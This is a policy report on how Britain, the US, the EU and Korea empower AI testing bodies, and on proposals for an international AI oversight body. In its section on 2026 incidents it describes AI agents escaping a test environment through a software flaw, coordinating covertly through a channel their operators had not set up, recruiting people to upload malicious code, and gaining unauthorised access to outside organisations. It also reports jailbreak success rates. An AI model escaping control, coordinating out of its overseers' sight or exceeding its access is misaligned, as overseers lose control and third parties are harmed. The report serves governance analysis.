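There is a good case for **independent funding**, which protects an agency from legislators and lobbyists but does little against its own leaders. The regulator of the mortgage company Fannie Mae used to depend on an annual vote in Congress for its budget. In 2006 it reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had tried to get Congress to hold back part of that budget until the regulator's director was replaced. In 2008 Congress created a new regulator, funded by fees on the companies it oversees. Fees on large financial companies also pay for the Office of Financial Research, but the Treasury cut the office anyway. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau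 draws its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting head declined to request the next instalment.

**Published reasons and court review** forced the Council to defend its decision on MetLife in detail and exposed gaps in its analysis. However, Dodd-Frank lets a designated company sue without giving anyone a similar right to challenge the Council for failing to designate one. A council that fears being sued therefore has a reason not to designate companies, which benefits those it might have chosen.

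**Central review of costs and benefits** might correct that imbalance. A White House office already reviews the major rules of most executive agencies, and the legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that any one industry would find it hard to capture the office because it deals with so many. They want the office to review agencies' failures to act as well. But it answers to the president, so a president who opposed designations could use its review to prevent them.

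## The British and American AI testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, test some of the most capable AI models in the world, but neither can make a company submit one for testing. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, by contrast, had a legal power and hardly used it. Both governments created their testing bodies in November 2023 without a vote in the legislature, and both are still at step 2 of the scale, with staff and money but no statute. In October 2026 British ministers asked Parliament for powers over AI developers, though not for AISI. In Washington, legislators have concentrated on giving CAISSI a basis in law.

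### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June and recruited researchers from AI companies and universities. In November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. None of this needed legislation, which partly explains why it took only seven months.

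At the summit, leading AI companies agreed that governments could test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to that access. Access had improved by late 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute's staff had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports had led it to change its systems.

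Companies could still choose what to share and when. Time magazine reported in August 2025 that Google had given the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public.

### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), ministers wanted a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that runs its own work at some distance from ministers.

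At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models and define what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised to explain how they would stay below that level and to decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded it.

The government has not introduced that bill. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it by at least a year in favour of a broader one. In February 2025 the government had renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or free speech. Five months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute had warned against describing AISI's role only in terms of national security.

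One reason for the delay is that people disagree about what the law is for. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government was still struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Researchers also disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress, and complained that no single body coordinates the many regulators that deal with some AI harms. A bill that only made AISI independent would have done little about those concerns.

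In early December 2026 Business Quarter reported that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, thought international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Meanwhile, incidents in summer 2026 had created pressure for a narrower law. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported AI agents doing things their operators had not intended. The AI minister described these cases to Parliament on 7 September (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In one, an agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not set up. Some agents tried to get real people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code to the internet.

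All the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Some test environments had faulty settings, some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to operate on that assumption after they reached the real internet.

Narayan told Parliament that following existing security advice and monitoring thoroughly would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If so, they happened because operators had not followed good advice, rather than because officials lacked the powers they needed. But the minister also said that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. If the agents could get past defences that met those standards, there is a case for putting duties on the companies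 that run the agents as well as on their potential victims.

The government also had to rely on what the operators chose to reveal, because no British law required AI developers to report such incidents. After detecting its own incident, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated, and published the results. It is now restricting internet access more tightly and monitoring its tests in real time.

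The government committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. It also turned to legislation already before Parliament.

### What the October clause would allow

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been in development for more than five years, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). It mostly concerns hospitals, utilities, data centres and their suppliers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that, by early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, which *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national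 security* (Ross Kelly, 2026) described as an "AI kill switch".

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, promised to explore changes to the Bill to cover the reporting of near misses and the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight. A week later the government tabled a new clause.

Telecompaper reported that the official aim is to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article in UnHerd, wrote that the powers would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and penalise those that refused.

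The clause reaches developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers, wherever the developer is based. The same applies if the customer builds on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If a British electricity network used an American model to decide how to reroute power after a fault, the government could ask the developer to show how the model behaves when it receives misleading data, and could penalise a refusal. A model that only wrote advertisements for shops would probably be outside the clause, however capable it was.

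The government would hold these powers, and ministers plan to settle the details later through regulations, after consulting industry. AISI would advise. In September Narayan said it would supply evidence and technical expertise while ministers considered whether to tighten the rules for autonomous systems. British telecoms security already divides the work this way. The clause would put some AI developers under a power at step 4 or higher, but AISI would remain at step 2, so this would not be a conversion.

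The Lords are due to examine further Commons amendments to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter, and both Houses must agree on the same text before it can become law. Even then, developers would probably have few new duties until ministers had written the regulations, just as the American law on reporting cyberattacks still needs its final rule.

Smith's strongest criticism is that Parliament would have too little chance to scrutinise the clause. The government tabled it at the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial changes, and Smith expected a single day's debate to be the only real chance to examine it. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute had advised ministers to leave technical details to later regulations, which supports the clause's design, but also not to rush.

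Smith also warned that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose access to them. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier models, so the 7 per cent must have other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' commercial priorities. The higher EU figure is consistent with the view that more regulation reduces access, although the EU also differs from Britain in other ways.

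Other critics think the Bill is too weak. Martin reported that a Lords committee on national resilience wanted it to cover more organisations and wanted regulators to have enough resources to enforce it.

### Should the testers also regulate?

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

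Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risks;
- no statutory power to get access to models;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- too few controls on models that companies train and use internally;
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
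- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model;
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models;
- inadequate liability and redress;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The October clause could help with several items on the MPs' list, especially access, independent checks and incident reporting, but only for models that essential services rely on. It does little for whistleblowers or people who want compensation. When the MPs published the list, a month after the clause appeared, they still said Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

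They argue that AISI needs powers for when cooperation fails. AISI's work has depended on companies' goodwill, which does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act if AISI considers a model dangerous and its developer disagrees.

The Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI should have a basis in law but should not become a regulator. Companies trust AISI as an independent technical body, much as they trust the US standards agency NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and it would lose that trust if it had to enforce rules against them. The institute wanted AISI to improve testing methods, promote international standards and support outside assessors, while companies remained responsible for showing that their models were safe.

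It also wanted ministers to have limited control over AISI, citing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had planned to make independent but never did. The institute thought the centre had become less effective as a result. It preferred the model of the National Data Guardian, who has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance on health data, while the Information Commissioner's Office handles enforcement.

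The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because neither requires AISI to fine anyone. The Tony Blair Institute objected to AISI holding powers, but it thought a new regulator might eventually be necessary and mentioned the option of giving ministers interim powers, which is close to what the October clause does. The MPs want the government, answering to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

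They disagree more about urgency. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute judged that frontier models posed cyber, biological and national security risks too limited to justify restrictive rules yet. That judgement is now out of date. In May 2026 AISI published tests showing that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate the length grows about 28-fold in two years, and the newest models were improving even faster. In that summer's incidents, agents got into real systems they were not supposed to reach.

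The example of American air crash investigators suggests that a power to demand access would do little to make companies less open if the body holding it could not punish them. But testing an AI model takes more cooperation than reading a flight recorder. AISI's staff may need a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and engineers who will explain why it behaves oddly. A law could force a company to provide the model, but it would be much harder to force its engineers to be helpful. Parliament could therefore give AISI a power to demand access, for use when a company refuses, and leave penalties to a regulator. This fits the evidence from other fields better than either full enforcement powers or none, although nobody has tried this arrangement with AISI.

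AISI's own incident is another reason to keep the roles apart. If AISI had been the regulator, it would have had to either investigate itself or leave its own breach outside the system it enforced. Recruitment may be a third reason. The MPs want to protect AISI's access to talent, and researchers who could work at an AI company might prefer running experiments to handling inspections and court cases.

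The minister's historical comparison supports giving somebody enforcement powers. In October, Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan used this history to explain why governments need expert institutions, and praised AISI's more than one hundred technical experts. But the 1833 inspectors could enter mills, make rules and punish owners, while AISI has none of those powers despite having far more staff.

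### An American centre with three names

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, which develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. Biden's order used a 1950 defence production law to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. This was a step 4 power, but it belonged to the Commerce Department, not the institute. The reporting requirement ended when President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

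The institute survived, but its purpose changed. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, and later leaders have left too. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which has since become CAISSI. He wanted the center to be the industry's main contact in government for testing and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

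The centre continued testing models under voluntary agreements, the first of which it had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

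That month the centre also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A company could use figures like these to choose between models.

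In June 2026 CAISSI stopped publishing evaluations. This matters more for CAISSI than it would for a regulator, which can act on its findings without publishing them. The influential bodies without powers, such as the Financial Action Task Force and the Cyber Safety Review Board, have mostly worked through decisions others could see. CAISSI can still privately tell a company about a flaw or brief other officials, but customers, foreign governments and legislators can no longer check what it finds.

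The centre also played only a small part in the export controls on Anthropic's models. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which companies need a licence to export sensitive technology. The department therefore has both legal power over AI companies and specialists who test their products. If the bureau and the centre had worked closely together, CAISI could have had the kind of influence that Britain's NCSC has over telecoms equipment.

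Authority has instead been moving towards the White House, along with the centre's senior officials. An elected government may reasonably want its AI experts close to the president. If White House staff decide what the experts can conclude or publish, that is political control, but the informal reporting that two former officials described to the Associated Press does not show this, let alone capture by the industry.

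### Bills to authorise the centre

In the United States, authorising a body and funding it are separate decisions. An authorising act creates the body or confirms its tasks, and often limits future spending. Congress provides the money each year in an appropriations act. In March 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute, which no act had authorised.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Progress |
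|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young | Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but it did not become law |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, 2024 | Representative Jay Obernolte | House committee approved it in September 2024, but it did not become law |
| Bill to put the centre into law, 2026 | Obernolte | House panel approved it in June 2026, which left votes in the full House and the Senate |

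The 2024 bills had industry support. That October, more than 60 companies, universities and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year. AI companies had reasons to like the idea, because a permanent federal testing body could save them from having to satisfy many different testers and could not punish them. Their self-interest does not make the idea a bad one, since others supported it too.

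Authorisation would make the centre harder to abolish, if the centre follows the pattern Lewis found among American agencies. Authorisation would also give particular congressional committees a reason to defend the centre and a clear right to question its director. Congress could go further by requiring the centre to publish its evaluations, giving its director a fixed term, or setting out who may instruct the centre. These provisions would address the recent problems more directly than authorisation alone.

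Authorisation alone would not let the centre demand a model or a company's test results, or stop a release. It would not guarantee money either, as the cuts at the cyber agency CISA showed. Under a statute with no rule on publication, the centre could still have stopped publishing in June.

Congress could give the power to demand information to a body other than the centre. Senator Ed Markey has proposed an investigation board with that power, but the board would not test models before release, so it would not replace the centre's work.

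### The two bodies compared

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical experts in October 2026 | A unit inside NIST that also draws on specialists from other agencies |
| Money | £400 million to the end of the decade, by the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 account | Up to $10 million in the 2024 appropriations act |
| Access to models | Voluntary, and sometimes only after release | Voluntary, through agreements with companies |
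| Published results | Yes, including an investigation of its own incident | Stopped publishing evaluations in June 2026 |
| Basis in law | None | None, though a House panel has approved a bill |
| Legal powers | None. The October 2026 clause would give powers to the government | None. Another bureau of the same department controls exports |

The amounts cover different periods, but the gap is wide even after adjusting for that. AISI's funding would come to more than £60 million a year if spread evenly over about six years.

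Despite its advantage in staff and money, AISI is not independent of Washington. In October, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government. Most leading developers are American, so AISI's access probably depends partly on American officials accepting the arrangement.

### Which conditions they meet

**A visible failure blamed on missing powers.** AISI partly meets this condition. The agent incidents were visible, and the government responded with a clause that gives AISI new powers. But Narayan mainly blamed weak controls, while the MPs pointed to the missing powers. CAISI does not yet meet the condition. The House panel approved Obernolte's bill in June, so it can hardly be a response to incidents over the summer, and a bill that only authorises the centre would not have let it investigate them.

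Britain has both a draft law and a sponsor for the October clause. The sponsor, Narayan, attends cabinet, and the government added the clause to a bill that was already near the end of its passage, a method more common in Washington than in London. No one is sponsoring statutory powers for AISI itself. In the United States, Obernolte has persistently sponsored CAISI, but to authorise the body rather than to give it such powers.

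The clause would give British ministers powers without requiring them to create a regulator that might disagree with them. Leaving AISI informal also suits them, because they can direct it without changing the law. The House committee that oversees NIST would benefit from authorising CAISI, because it would have a permanent body to supervise. The White House has less reason to want a statute that protects CAISI from its instructions.

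AISI's greatest strength is its expert staff and their reputation, but this has not led to powers and may have made powers seem less necessary. The Takeover Panel was in the same position for 38 years. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and ChatGPT Agent showed that it also had skilled staff, but departures and unpublished results have made that reputation harder to keep.

Britain has little power to make leading AI developers comply, because most of them are in the United States or China. The October clause partly solves this by working through the hospital, power company or data centre that uses the model. Even if a foreign developer ignored a British penalty, its customer in Britain could not easily ignore its own regulator.

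The United States has much stronger points of control. Several of the largest AI companies are based there, sell to the federal government, and need licences for some of their exports. CAISI controls none of these points, but Congress could give its findings some force through the existing export licensing process, by requiring the Commerce Department to consider the centre's tests before deciding on a licence.

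## AI bodies with a legal basis in Europe and Korea, and the international network

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to an AI model, restrict its sale in the European Union and fine its developer, none of which AISI or CAISI can do. A South Korean law that took effect in January 2026 names the country's AI safety institute but gives the powers over companies to a minister. Testers from the EU and South Korea belong to an international network that cannot compel anyone, and several governments now want a stronger international body.

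### A European office set up before its law

EU legislators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Before they formally adopted it, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created an AI Office inside one of the Commission's departments, effective 21 February, so that preparations could start at once. Most of the Office's officials were redeployed from within the department. The Office was at step 2 of the scale.

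Britain and the United States also set up their institutes by executive action, but the European office was created with a law already prepared for it. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Commission holds the powers and the Office's staff use them. This is only loosely a case of an informal body gaining authority, because nobody had to persuade a legislature to give powers to an existing adviser, and the Commission had already been fining companies under competition law for decades.

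The Commission's new powers mainly concern general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers have had to document their models since August 2025, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce risks such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. For the first year the Office could only ask for cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed a voluntary code on how to comply, while Meta did not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

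### How the Commission can act against a developer

1. **Dialogue.** The Office discusses a company's risk assessments with its staff. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.
2. **Information.** The Commission can require technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
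3. **Evaluation.** It can test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents leave questions open. It can also do this if its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, issues a formal alert about a serious risk.
4. **Measures.** It can tell the company to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. A company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
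5. **Fines.** The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to get the same access as the developer's own employees, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. AISI gets such access only when a developer agrees to it.

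The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a formal case if a model appears to break the rules and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping the model off the market. Ordinary cases take longer because the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can impose a fine.

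Because the Commission fines these developers itself, a case does not have to wait for a lead authority in one country, as the WhatsApp case did. National authorities still supervise most other AI systems. The Commission's powers may still take a long time to produce results. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the law applying to the largest platforms, but it did not impose its first fine, €120 million on X, until December 2025, two years later.

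### Are there enough people to enforce it?

In June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the others promote AI research and its use in industry. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports 71 people in the two units that matter most for enforcement, AI safety and regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

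AISI has more than 100 technical experts and no enforcement duties. In a report Christoph cites, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit. Applications for its lead scientific adviser post closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only when enforcement was about to begin in the summer of 2026. The Commission has also hired outside specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help it recognise models that might evade human oversight (The Irish Times, 2026).

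Using outsiders for a formal evaluation is harder. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contract the expert had with an AI developer in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against capture, but people who know how to test the most advanced models have often worked with the companies that make them. Christoph thought there were already few qualified evaluators.

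### Where the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not say which companies received the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Two of that summer's agent incidents then became the main subject. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*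 (2026), the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control.

Some headlines have called this an investigation, which is slightly premature. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had used a step 4 power on both companies but had not formally accused either of anything.

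It is uncertain whether the Commission could win a case, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the Commission might answer that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks properly. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not obviously cover an agent that accidentally breaks out of a test environment. A court may have to decide. If the exemption holds, the Commission will have strong powers over models on the market but little say over testing before release, when these incidents occurred.

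### Korea's institute is in the law but holds no powers

South Korea's government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills and took effect on 22 January 2026.

The act lets the science minister run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing ways to evaluate AI systems, working on standards and cooperating with other countries. The institute therefore has a basis in statute, which puts it at step 3. That basis is weak because the act allows the minister to run an institute but doesn't require it, so a later minister could probably close it without a vote in the assembly.

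The minister's own powers are stronger. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to investigate and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. Large foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there for the ministry to deal with.

| | European AI Office | Korean AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the Commission under the AI Act | A body the science minister may run |
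| Who holds powers over companies | The Commission | The science minister |
| Training computation at which the extra duties for the most powerful models normally begin | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Largest fine on a developer of a general-purpose model | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

A fine of $20,000 would not trouble a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. The ministry also said it would impose no fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt, after Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready. An order to stop could matter more than the fine, because defying it would damage a company's relations with the government of a large market. The ministry does not seem to have tested this power on a leading developer.

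The British government plans a similar split, with ministers holding the powers and AISI advising them. Korea's version also gives its advisory institute a legal basis. The Korean institute still cannot require a company to let it test a model, and its influence depends on how often the minister acts on its findings.

### A network that tests together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done when they renamed themselves.

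The members have published the results of three joint exercises.

- In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
- In June 2025 members reported on two models, from Mistral and Google, that they had tested in ten languages. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the software that graded the answers still needed people to check it.
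- In July 2025 they published tests of AI agents, one part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, the other on cyberattacks. Much of the report concerned method. Small choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets, could change the result.

These exercises are useful groundwork because governments cannot rely on each other's tests if the same model passes in Singapore and fails in London because the testers set it up differently. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the members did not need a company's permission. The exercises have not shown that the network could get access to an unreleased model from a reluctant developer.

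The network has no treaty and can't make its members test a model, publish a result or act on one, which puts it at step 1. It can't make them share information either, so it lost a source when CAISSI stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026. Christoph says the members are developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation, and suggests that the EU's enforcement could produce information that regulators elsewhere can use. For that to happen, the Commission would have to share what it obtains, but its procedural rules protect companies' business secrets.

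Most members also lack national powers they could use on the network's behalf, unlike Europe's data protection authorities, whose network could draw on such powers. Among the founders, the Commission can compel developers of the most advanced models to cooperate, but most of the other members' testing bodies must rely on voluntary cooperation.

### Proposals for an international body

In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Regulators and standard setters from different countries would watch for AI dangers that could spread across borders and coordinate a response. As the FSB does with financial reforms, such a board could set common expectations and publish reviews of how well each member met them, but it would not regulate companies.

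Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something with more force the same year, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for AI safety.
2. Each country writes them into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the country does so, and certifies it if the answer is yes.
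4. Members refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

The third step resembles the Financial Action Task Force's assessments. The fourth goes further because governments would promise in advance to restrict trade, while the task force mostly relies on banks to react to its lists.

Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU backs, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen has said that talks are also under way in the G7. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but does not inspect anyone. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 over American opposition.

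The most recent plan came on 30 November 2026, when Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Promises of disclosure and checks mean little unless somebody monitors them, so a compact could lead to a board of the kind Bremmer and Suleyman described. The G20 created the FSB, but only during a financial crisis, and even then gave it no binding powers.

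### The case against

Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a board without those two governments would mostly review countries that have no such companies to regulate. By contrast, the countries that wrote the Basel banking standards were home to most of the large international banks. Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", Uuk reports, and his government objects to international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

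Supporters can answer that a government can have power over a company it does not host. The Commission sent its requests to two American companies because they sell in Europe. A large enough group of importing countries could agree on common conditions for access to their markets, which is the idea behind the certification proposal. But these countries also depend on the models, and one that needs a foreign model to defend its hospitals against hackers will hesitate to ban it. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an EU plan that consists mostly of recommendations while Brussels relies on negotiated access to American systems.

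Rivalry between the United States and China is a more serious problem. Each government treats leading models as a source of military and economic strength, and inspectors who can examine a model properly might also learn how to copy it. Both countries belong to the FSB, so rivals can share a supervisory body, but they share that one because a banking collapse in one country would hurt the other. Advanced AI gives each a reason to get ahead, so to share a similar body for AI, they would need to believe that an escaped agent or an AI-designed attack threatened them both. The incidents of 2026 make that easier to believe, but they did limited damage, and neither government has offered to let the other's experts examine its companies' models.

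Another objection is that governments should pass national laws first and connect the enforcers afterwards, as happened with data protection. The FSB reviews what central banks and regulators do with powers they already have, but most countries have no authority over advanced AI models. The history of the Financial Action Task Force suggests that the order can be reversed, because many countries wrote or tightened their money-laundering laws after it published its recommendations. That worked because banks cared about its lists, and an AI board would need customers, insurers or cloud providers to care as much about its reviews.

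Slowness is another argument against a formal organisation. The Basel output floor will have taken more than 12 years to go from publication to full effect in the EU, while models improved greatly within months in AISI's cyber tests. An international body would probably have to agree on procedures, such as who must report an incident and how quickly, and leave technical limits to people who could revise them several times a year.

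According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU was hoping in November for a global agreement after the American midterm elections. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need both the United States and China to accept its text in 2027. They are most likely to accept a set of principles that leaves inspection to each government.
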